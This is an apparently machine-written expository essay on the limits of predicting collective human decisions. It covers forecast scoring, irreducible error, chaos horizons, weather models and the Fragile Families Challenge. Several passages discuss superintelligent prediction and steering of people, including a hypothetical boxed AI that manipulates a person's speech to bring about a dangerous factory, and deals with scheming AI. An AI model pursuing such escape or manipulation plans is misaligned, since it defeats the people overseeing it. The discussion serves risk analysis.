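# Limits on Predicting Collective Human Decisions, Even for a Far More Capable Modeler

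## What it means to predict a collective decision

A collective decision is an outcome that many people's choices produce together, such as an election result, a revolt, a market price or a war. A modeler is whoever or whatever predicts it. Suppose a country signs a treaty promising not to build a certain weapon, and a modeler far more capable than any human has to judge whether the country will keep the promise for ten years. The answer depends on the choices of ministers, generals, voters and the leaders of rival states, and some of those who will matter most in the tenth year don't hold office yet.

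In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could see the future as plainly as the past. Writers on AI risk have returned to the question of how much an intelligence could foresee, because a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, would be much harder to resist if it could predict how people would respond to its plans. Bargains also depend on prediction. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that acausal trade, in which each party acts on a prediction of the other without any contact between them, requires each to foresee that the other will follow through. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* says the central bottleneck in deals between people and AI systems is the difficulty humans have making credible commitments.

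### Fixing the question

Whether the country's conduct is "predictable" depends on what exactly the modeler has to predict, in how much detail, how far ahead and from what information. The chance of a breach is different if a secret laboratory counts as one than if only a public withdrawal does. How far ahead the prediction reaches matters just as much. If the country has a 96.5% chance of keeping its word in any given year, provided it has kept it so far, then a prediction that it will comply next year is fairly safe, but the chance that it complies for all ten years is 0.965 to the tenth power, or about 70%.

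The difficulty of a prediction also depends on what information the modeler has. A modeler that must commit to a forecast on the day of signing has a harder job than one that can update it every January. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, argue that a forecaster can predict a film's total takings far better after seeing its opening weekend, but that her forecast is then little more than the observation that a successful film will stay successful. They also object that advocates of forecasting methods cite success on easy targets, such as a city's flu cases a few days ahead, as if it showed that a pandemic could be predicted equally well months ahead.

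A country's total births are easier to predict than which of its people will have a child. The United States recorded 3,606,400 births in 2025, 1% fewer than the year before, according to CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026). The agency's statistics centre, NCHS, put the 2024 total 1% above that of 2023 in *Final U.S. Birth Data Show a 1% Fertility Rate Decrease* (2025). A forecast that repeated the previous year's total would have been off by about 1% both times. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the Dutch adults whom the best model built on national registers predicted would have a child within a three-year period, only 55% did.

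The total is steady because unpredictable differences between individuals mostly cancel out. The American rate was 53.1 births for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, which implies about 68 million women. If each had the same chance of giving birth, independently of the others, chance alone would typically move the yearly total about 1,800 births, or 0.05%, from its expected value. The real total moved more than ten times as far, so something must have influenced many women in the same direction at once, and shared influences do not cancel out.

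Predicting who will win an election can be easy or hard, depending on how close the race is. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the leading candidate's share in a two-candidate race is typically off by three points. If she expects 60%, she can be almost certain who will win, even though she has almost no chance of predicting the exact vote. If she expects 50.5%, the same typical error gives the favourite only about a 57% chance of winning.

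A collective decision can therefore resemble either the birth total or the individual birth. Keeping or breaking a treaty is a single event with a yes-or-no outcome, even though the many people involved make it look like an aggregate, a quantity summed or averaged over people whose surprises offset one another. There are no other countries with the same ministers and neighbours over which the prediction error could average out.

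### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. She can be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely than others. If one treaty in ten fails within a decade, a forecaster who gives every treaty a 90% chance of lasting that long is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the treaties that will last from those that will fail.

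The Brier score reveals that weakness. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. According to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat that score by 0.13 points on mostly geopolitical questions, which implies a score of about 0.12.

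For quantities such as a vote share, researchers more often report R², the share of the variation in an outcome that predictions account for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. R² depends heavily on whether one scores groups or individual cases. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of how widely posts spread on Twitter. Its R² was about 0.98 for averages over groups of posts, but about 0.34 for individual posts.

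Skill measures how much a prediction improves on a simple benchmark. It is usually calculated as one minus the ratio of the forecaster's error to the benchmark's error, so a forecaster who only equals the benchmark has a skill of zero. Without this comparison, a high rate of correct answers may mean very little. Martin and colleagues describe a model whose makers reported high accuracy at identifying posts that would pass a certain number of shares, but a naive rule also did extremely well at this task. Similarly, if 96.5% of treaties survive any given year, predicting that a treaty will survive is right 96.5% of the time but has no skill.

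### Where the error comes from

Suppose that the true chance of the country keeping its promise for ten years is 0.7, in the sense that 70% of countries matching it on everything the modeler can measure would do so. A forecaster announces some probability *f*. With probability 0.7 the promise holds and she scores (1 − *f*)²; with probability 0.3 it fails and she scores *f*². Her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*², which rearranges to

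0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)².

The 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, and no choice of *f* can lower it. A forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected score of exactly 0.21. One who says 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, and the extra 0.04 comes from her overconfidence. She would have had the same expected score if she had said 0.5.

The 0.21 is irreducible error, which remains even after the best possible use of the information available for the task. The 0.04 is learning error, the extra error from falling short of that best use because of a poor method or too few similar past cases. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) applies the same split to squared error in general. Irreducible error is then the average variance of outcomes within groups of cases that look identical to the forecaster, and learning error is the average squared distance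 between the forecasts and the true means of those groups. More past cases or a better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. Reducing the irreducible error requires changing the outcome being predicted or the measurements used to predict it, which changes the task.

Irreducible error sets a ceiling on the accuracy any modeler could reach on a given task with given information. That ceiling can be surprisingly low. Suppose half the treaties in a set have a true chance of 0.7 and the other half have a true chance of 0.3. A forecaster who knows which are which has an expected Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Her R² and her skill over that benchmark are both 0.16, even though she has made no mistakes.

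The two sorts of error are hard to tell apart in practice from a single event. If the treaty holds, the forecaster who said 0.9 scores 0.01 and the one who correctly said 0.7 scores 0.09, where lower is better, so the worse forecaster gets the better score seven times in ten. It would take about 80 independent questions of this kind for the gap between them to reach two standard errors, and a country's decade can't be repeated to provide them.

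### Chance and ignorance

The distinction between irreducible error and learning error is different from the distinction between chance and ignorance. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty can in principle be removed. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin toss, but could look the word up in a dictionary.

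The equation fails once the modeler can measure something new. For example, it might learn whether the opposition party in each country privately supports the treaty. Among the countries that had all looked alike, the two thirds with such support have a 95% chance of keeping the promise, and the rest have a 20% chance. The overall rate is still 70%, but the best expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.085, even though the modeler is no more intelligent. About 60% of the "irreducible" error came from not knowing the opposition's views, and was irreducible only for a modeler who could not learn them.

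Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setting, since two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available. Some work in machine learning accepts this and uses "aleatoric" for whatever the current measurements leave open. *JUCAL* (2026), for example, states that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. That makes "aleatoric" almost a synonym for irreducible error. For a modeler that might measure far more than people can, it is more useful to reserve "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that would remain after every possible measurement. The irreducible error on an actual task then includes both that uncertainty and any ignorance the available measurements can't remove.

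Lundberg and colleagues list three sources of irreducible error that apply fairly directly to the treaty. Something may happen after the modeler has taken its measurements, such as a financial crisis in the sixth year. Something relevant may have existed at the time but gone unrecorded, such as an understanding between two generals. Or the record may be too coarse, as when a survey notes only that a voter is "in favour" and not whether she would still be if it meant losing her job. Better measurement could capture the generals' understanding and the strength of the voter's support. It could help predict the crisis only if the causes were already visible to someone on the day of signing.

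More data does not always remove learning error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. A hidden fair coin determines what happens in one situation, but every past record comes from a different situation, which the coin does not affect. A forecaster learns nothing about the coin from these records, however many she has, though a single observation of the first situation would be enough to learn how it landed. Treaty records may have the same limitation. Forecasters could learn almost nothing from decades of peacetime compliance about what a government does when an enemy army crosses the border.

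### A ceiling, and how low it lies

The claim that superintelligent prediction has a ceiling short of perfect accuracy is easy to confuse with a stronger claim about how low that ceiling is. The stronger claim is that, for collective decisions people care about, even a modeler with unlimited intelligence would remain too uncertain about what a society will do to rely on its own predictions.

Astral Codex Ten calls it uncontroversial that even the best possible forecaster could not reach 100% accuracy on every question, since one could always ask about quantum events that are unpredictable in principle. It treats the location of the limit as the real subject of dispute. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that the limit is low in particular domains. It defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the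 laws of physics. Such a system could have little advantage over humans at a task either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nothing could do it well. Whether a limit is low enough to matter depends on how the prediction is used. A 70% chance that a promise will be kept may satisfy a merchant with fifty separate contracts, but it is far too low for a state that would disarm on the basis of that promise.

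The upper limit of accuracy also matters to anyone deciding whether to build a better modeler. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines predictability as this limit and notes that the potential gain from improving a method depends on how far the best existing method falls short of it, so when the gap is narrow, further work will bring little even if present accuracy is poor.

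Low accuracy does not by itself show that the ceiling on accuracy is low. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) reports low accuracy across a broad range of life outcomes, but such a result could reflect chance, missing measurements or learning error. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that uniformly low scores in an earlier challenge of the same type do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because larger datasets and more informative features might raise the scores. The best accuracy achieved so far on a task shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. An upper bound requires an argument about where the remaining error comes from, and Heninger and Johnson base theirs on chaos theory.

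## Chaos and how far ahead anyone can see

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but any small error in a modeler's knowledge of its present state grows until predictions are no better than guesses. Chaos is compatible with Laplace's picture, because an intelligence that knew the present exactly and calculated exactly would still predict the future correctly. If its knowledge of the present were even slightly wrong, it could predict only the near future, and only approximately.

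### How fast errors grow

One of the simplest chaotic systems repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.64, then 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82. Starting from 0.201, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but by the eighth step the first sequence is at 0.40 and the second is at 0.13.

Mathematicians call this property sensitive dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the usual definition, in which two copies of a system that start a small distance δ apart are about δe^(λ*t) apart after time *t*. Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate, and it is positive in a chaotic system. For the rule above, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, so an error doubles on average at every step. The growth stops once the error is as large as the range of states the system can reach.

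The definition also gives the horizon. Suppose a modeler's initial error is δ and the largest error it can tolerate is Δ. Its predictions are useful until the time *T* at which δe^(λ*T*) equals Δ, and solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(Δ/δ) / λ.

A modeler can reduce δ by measuring better or by inferring more from existing measurements. Neither reduces λ, which is a property of the system. Reducing δ also helps little, because the forecast horizon depends on its logarithm. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, the modeler must shrink it to a millionth of the tolerable error to see twice as far ahead, and to a billionth to see three times as far. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return on precision.

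### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analysed an idealised pinball table on which a ball rolls without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a small distance *d*, the ball hits the disk at a different point, where the surface's angle differs by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles that difference, so when the ball reaches the next disk, its path is at least 2*Ld*/*R* away from the original. With these dimensions, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

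Suppose the modeler knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the modeler can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. With λ equal to ln 5 per bounce and a tolerable error of 2 cm, the horizon formula gives a *T* of 11.9 bounces, which matches this result. A modeler that knew the position only to a tenth of a micrometre could still predict between seven and eight bounces, so making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds about four bounces.

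Heninger treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit on how precisely a ball's position can be known, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position is fixed more precisely. For something as heavy as a steel ball, the principle allows much better precision. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the quantum limit is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Even so, knowing the position ten million times more precisely would let the modeler predict only about ten more bounces.

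### From atoms to societies

AI Impacts built a general argument on calculations like this one. No modeler can remove all uncertainty about the microscopic state of the world, and chaos amplifies that uncertainty until it extends to events people can see. Some of what happens in brains and societies is chaotic, so any intelligence will predict some things about people poorly, however fast it computes and however much psychology it knows.

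Some microscopic uncertainty almost certainly cannot be removed. Besides quantum effects, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites heat as a source of this uncertainty. Anyone who could track individual molecules could sort the fast ones from the slow ones and so create a temperature difference without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. But a modeler of treaties would also be uncertain about much larger things, such as what two generals said to each other last week. Chaos would turn that ignorance into serious forecasting errors long before the atomic limit mattered.

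It is less clear whether chaos carries uncertainty all the way up from atoms to behaviour. If the dynamics at some intermediate scale are not chaotic, small disturbances average out there and don't affect anything larger. Engineers design computers so that the jitter of atoms in a transistor almost never turns a 0 into a 1. The human eye seems to amplify some small disturbances and average out others. According to AI Impacts, a single particle of light can trigger a light-sensitive cell, but the retina doesn't appear to signal the brain until it has detected nearly ten. AI Impacts thinks an unbroken chain of amplification is likely in at least some parts of the brain some of the time, but acknowledges that this is difficult to show.

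Even the most famous example of amplification is disputed. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules damps out a disturbance as small as a wingbeat. They don't deny that weather models are sensitive to their starting conditions, but sensitivity to errors of one size doesn't guarantee sensitivity to much smaller ones.

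The evidence for chaos in nervous systems is strongest at small scales. In one experiment that AI Impacts describes, connected neurons from a guinea pig behaved chaotically, and uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In another, researchers showed flashing lights to the retinas of salamanders and humans. At low frequencies every flash produced the same response. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. The smell-processing neurons of rabbits normally fire chaotically, but they switch abruptly to a regular rhythm when the animal detects a smell it has learned.

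The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is mixed. Electrical recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

People can predict quite easily that a minister will attend Tuesday's cabinet meeting. If prediction errors doubled every half second for everything she did, they would grow a trillionfold in 20 seconds, and nobody could predict what she would do in the next hour. AI Impacts accepts that people can make such predictions, and suggests that the relevant parts of the brain often don't behave chaotically, or that their chaos has stable averages. It adds that people predict one another partly by putting themselves in the other's place, using a brain of much the same design. Fast chaos in neurons therefore sharply limits how well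 anyone can predict the minister's exact thoughts and movements, but it implies much less about how well they can predict whether she will vote to ratify a treaty.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence for chaos at the scale of societies is thin. It reports having "little expertise" in the area and aims only to show that some chaotic behaviour exists above the level of the individual. Its clearest example is traffic, which engineers model as a fluid and whose flow can vary chaotically. It also cites studies that found chaos in financial markets, but doubts them because chaos is hard to distinguish from noise when so many things vary at once, and because traders would exploit any pattern until it disappeared. It leaves historians to judge whether one person can change the course of history.

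None of this measures a Lyapunov exponent for an election, a revolt or an alliance. Without λ and a way to express a country's political state as numbers with an error δ, we can't use the horizon formula to tell whether treaties become unpredictable after ten months or a hundred years. Looking for a single figure probably makes little sense, because sensitivity to small disturbances depends on the situation. It is low in a landslide election but may be extreme in a close one, or in a crowd close to the point where a few more protesters would bring out many others.

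### Ways around the horizon

Even where chaos sets a short horizon, a modeler may still be able to predict averages. Under the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), a person who knows the starting number to six decimal places can't predict the number after thirty steps, but she can predict that, for almost any starting number, it will be above 0.9 about 20% of the time in the long run. Heninger and Johnson agree that simple chaotic systems have predictable statistics of this kind, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. They also point out that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and in others the long-run pattern depends on where the system started. The failure rate of treaties might have either problem. A rate measured over decades when two powers dominated the world may not apply once there are five.

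A modeler can also avoid the chaotic parts of a problem. Readers of Heninger's pinball article objected that he had proved a limit on predicting an undisturbed ball and then drawn a conclusion about skill at the game. Good players rarely let the ball bounce among the disks. They catch it on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. Heninger had described this strategy himself, as evidence that the chaotic region limits what players can do there. The critics are right that his calculation doesn't limit how high a player can score. States can avoid chaotic parts of a problem too. Two that can't predict each other's conduct over ten years might agree to monthly inspections, so that neither has to rely on a ten-year forecast.

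The third possibility is to steer. Suppose a controller measures a chaotic system at regular intervals of length τ, with an error of up to ε, and each time pushes the system back towards the path it wants. Just after a correction the system is within about ε of that path. By the next one the gap has grown to about εe^(λτ). The controller succeeds if that gap is still tolerable and if its strongest push, which moves the system by a distance *u*, is enough to close it. Ignoring any disturbances that arise between corrections, this requires roughly

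τ < ln(*m*/ε) / λ, where *m* is the smaller of Δ and *u*.

The horizon formula still applies, but it now limits only the time between corrections, and control can continue indefinitely. A pinball machine that measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict just over three bounces without corrections. If it can nudge the ball by a little over half a millimetre after each bounce, it can keep the ball among the disks indefinitely, without anything close to atomic precision. If it can act only after every fourth bounce, the error grows to 6 cm between corrections and the ball escapes.

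AI Impacts states a similar condition in words. The controller must act within the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, and its inputs must be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. A controller with precise measurements can wait somewhat longer than 1/λ, as the formula shows. The second requirement is harder to meet when the system being controlled is a person. AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain would take inputs more than once a second, some of them microscopic and inside the skull. Influencing how someone votes takes far less than complete control, and experiments on persuasion can measure how well anyone can do it.

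To steer a society, a modeler would need up-to-date measurements and a continuing means of influence, and it would have to correct small deviations before they became large. It would also have rivals, such as an opposition party that watches the same polls and pushes in the other direction. The possibility of steering doesn't help a modeler that must commit itself on the day a treaty is signed and can't intervene afterwards.

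Some critics of AI Impacts' argument accept that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but deny that this would stop one from outsmarting humanity. They say that because chaos is common and planning requires prediction, the same reasoning would imply that humans can't make plans, which they clearly can. Chaos would protect humanity from a more intelligent adversary only if people had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, leaving the adversary little more to find, and there is no obvious reason to believe they have.

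This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence harmless, but specific long-range predictions can still be impossible. AI Impacts gives an example of a plan that depends on them. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in her next conversation, and the consequences lead step by step to the construction of a dangerous factory. The AI can't correct the plan along the way, so every step has to be predictable in advance. An AI that could watch events and intervene repeatedly would not need to foresee them so precisely.

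The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have suggested that intelligence matters less as the time horizon grows. AI Impacts reports that they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, who supposedly plan further ahead. AI Impacts is only partly persuaded. It thinks chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence without eliminating it, and that chief executives may owe their jobs to other qualities, such as charisma. It also doubts that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

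### What weather forecasting shows

The atmosphere is a useful comparison because scientists know its equations, measure it constantly and can check their forecasts every day. For more than half a century, the accepted limit on forecasting a particular day's weather has been about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

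In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit. The horizon formula holds only if errors of all sizes grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a model that forecasts storm systems accurately for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes into which the model divides the atmosphere confines the errors to smaller features, but those errors double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, the one after that 0.875, and so on. The total approaches 14 days but never reaches it, however small the boxes. Under the horizon formula, a small enough δ would allow a forecast of any length.

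Modern simulations broadly agree with the two-week figure. Kerry Emanuel of MIT, a co-author of one such study, told Penn State that the horizon was around two weeks, remarkably close to Lorenz's estimate. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations in which a tenfold reduction in today's initial errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics from about 10 days to about 15. That gain corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half. A second tenfold reduction would probably add less. Selz and Craig explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) that once initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, the fast growth of small-scale errors becomes the main problem.

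Machine-learning models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on many measures of accuracy up to about ten days ahead, and Vonich and Hakim used one machine-learning model, GraphCast, to challenge the limit itself. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran GraphCast forward from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared the forecast with what had happened. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as small as the usual errors in weather records, but they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 of these cases, which they optimised over a longer period, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill to 33 days.

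These forecasts relied on hindsight, because the method uses the outcome to find the right starting state. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such states in real time. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from describing the atmosphere more accurately and how much from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When they gave the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Errors within GraphCast double about once a day, and at that rate an error would grow about a billionfold in thirty days. Even if the atmosphere is predictable for a month in principle, a forecaster might have to know its present state more precisely than any network of instruments could measure it.

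Vonich and Hakim suggest another interpretation, that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. Experiments with GraphCast can't settle this, because AI models like it don't seem to reproduce the way small errors spread to large weather patterns. Selz and Craig gave six AI models starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, differences that small grew rapidly in stormy regions and reached the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. In some of the AI models, the differences didn't grow rapidly early on. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the same model ran on another type of processor.

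*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. At large scales the forecasts spread apart realistically. The clearest failure was NeuralGCM-ENS, whose spread at scales of about 400 km started more than ten times too small and stayed too small. The other three started with as much small-scale spread as the physics-based system, so they offered less of a test.

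Missing detail may even help the models predict accurately. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks trained on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted those variables well. Networks trained on the full data behaved more like the true system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The coarse data let the first group learn the average influence of the fast variables without learning their rapid error growth. The paper also compared versions of Pangu-Weather, and useful forecasts lasted 9.3 days when the model advanced the weather 24 hours at a time but only 2.0 days when it advanced 1 hour at a time. Part of that difference may arise simply because the 1-hour version feeds its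 own errors back into itself 24 times as often.

A modeler of societies might likewise predict a country's policy better from a few slow variables, such as its wealth and alliances, than from a simulation of every citizen. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day that closely matched the present one, but neural networks don't need such a match. A calculated limit can therefore be wrong by a very large factor if it assumes the wrong method.

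The two-week limit applies to the weather on a given day, but forecasters can predict some averages much further ahead. The European forecasting centre ECMWF reported in 2015 that it could predict the monthly sea temperatures associated with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, several months in advance. How far ahead forecasters can predict also varies from day to day. To judge how far ahead to trust a forecast, meteorologists typically run it about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The longer the runs stay close together, the more predictable the weather is.

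A modeler could test its confidence about a treaty in the same way, by simulating the next ten years many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of results would be informative only if errors grew in the simulation as they do in the world. Chen and colleagues cite a test of Pangu-Weather in which three ways of varying the starting state all produced too narrow a range of forecasts. A simulation trained on yearly surveys and election results could have the same fault, and its runs might give similar results for a treaty that was close to collapse.

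## How well individual lives can be predicted

Social scientists have measured how well they can predict individual lives, although nobody has measured how fast errors grow in a society. The best-known test of individual prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which hundreds of researchers used the same records of children's first nine years to try to predict how the children and their families were doing when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported that none of the researchers predicted these outcomes accurately.

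### The Fragile Families Challenge

The records came from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, deliberately including many whose parents were not married. Interviewers spoke to the parents at the birth and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By the age-9 visit they were also questioning the child and the child's teacher. On some visits they tested the children's vocabulary and reading, recorded their height and weight, and made notes on the home and neighbourhood. By 2020, researchers had used the data in more than 750 journal articles.

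When the organisers began planning the Challenge, outside researchers had not yet seen any answers from the age-15 interviews, so the organisers could use the common task method, a research design borrowed from machine learning. In this method, all participants attempt the same prediction task with the same data, and the organiser scores every attempt in the same way, on cases whose outcomes the participants have never seen. This prevents a team from scoring well by memorising its data, and if many teams score poorly, the result is hard to attribute to any one researcher or technique.

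Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. For half the families (2,121), they also received six outcomes from age 15, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The organisers received 457 applications, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes they were given, so they weren't strictly forecasting. Someone forecasting when the children were 9 would have had no such examples, and Salganik and colleagues note that this would have been harder.

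The best score for each outcome was low. The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical size of a prediction's errors as a fraction of the errors from guessing the average every time. The last column below uses this fraction to show how much the best team improved on guessing the average.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship (hunger, unpaid bills and similar problems) | 0.23 | 12% |
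| School grades | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit (the child's self-reported perseverance) | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction from the home | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Main caregiver took part in job training | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Main caregiver lost a job through a layoff | 0.03 | 1.5% |

A model of a rare event can be useful despite a low R². Suppose that 6% of families are evicted, and that a model can identify a tenth of families whose risk is 24%, while the rest have a risk of 4%. Its R² is only about 0.06, even though the first group has six times the risk of the rest. A charity with a limited budget for rent support could use these predictions to decide whom to help. But about three quarters of the high-risk families would keep their homes anyway, and 60% of evictions would happen outside that group, so the predictions would be much too poor to tell any particular family what will happen to it.

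The teams' methods also improved little on a simple calculation. The organisers compared the submissions with a standard regression that used four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome itself at age 9, or something close to it. The best submissions, many of which used complex methods and thousands of variables, were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many of the others were less accurate.

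The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, so combining submissions barely helped. The size of an error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique. Every team predicted some children's grades well and missed the same few badly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that first place was partly luck. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the families used for scoring, a different team won on grades more than half the time.

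This is good evidence that no technique available in 2017 would have done much better on the same files, but weaker evidence that the families were inherently unpredictable. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because when all the teams predict close to the average, they will all be badly wrong about a child with unusually high or low grades. The teams also learned from the same 2,121 families. If that was too few, they would all have had much the same learning error, and their agreement would not have revealed it.

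Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

### From six outcomes to 484

In October 2026, Emily Cantrell, Matthew Salganik and two colleagues tested whether the Challenge's organisers had happened to choose six unusually difficult outcomes, by predicting almost everything suitable that the same study had recorded at age 15. For *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they started with 1,616 variables and added 41 scales, which combine several answers into one measure, and two outcomes from the Challenge. They then dropped 1,175 that would have been hard to compare, such as questions that only some people had to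 answer, which left 484.

For each outcome, the researchers tried every combination of 2 ways of rescaling the data, 10 ways of selecting up to 50 predictors and 17 types of model. With different settings for each type, this came to as many as 15,160 models per outcome. Among so many models, one will do well on a given test by luck, so they used one part of the data to choose the best model and another part to score it.

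The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Few people would want to predict some of these outcomes, such as whether the interviewer found the home dark inside or thought the teenager seemed nervous, so the median doesn't summarize how predictable the important parts of life are. The new study covered five of the Challenge's six outcomes. For all five, the winning team's score lay within the new estimate's margin of error, so the automated search did about as well as the best of the 160 human teams.

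A few outcomes were much more predictable. The highest R² was 0.63, for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, followed by 0.62 for the teenager's height. Other physical measurements, such as weight and skin colour, had values between about 0.5 and 0.6. R² was 0.53 for household income and 0.47 for whether the main caregiver had ever smoked regularly.

Most of this accuracy came from predicting that things would stay as they were, which required no sophisticated modelling. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome. They defined skill as the difference between the two R² values, rather than the usual ratio of errors. The median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was 0.06. For household income,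 the one-variable regression did as well as the winning model, with an R² of 0.53. That variable was presumably an earlier measure of the family's income.

For height, a regression on two variables matched the winning model's R² of 0.62. The variables were the child's sex and the child's height at age 9 compared with others of that age. Height had at first looked like an exception because the winning model was compared with a regression on sex alone, which had an R² of 0.33, or 0.29 lower.

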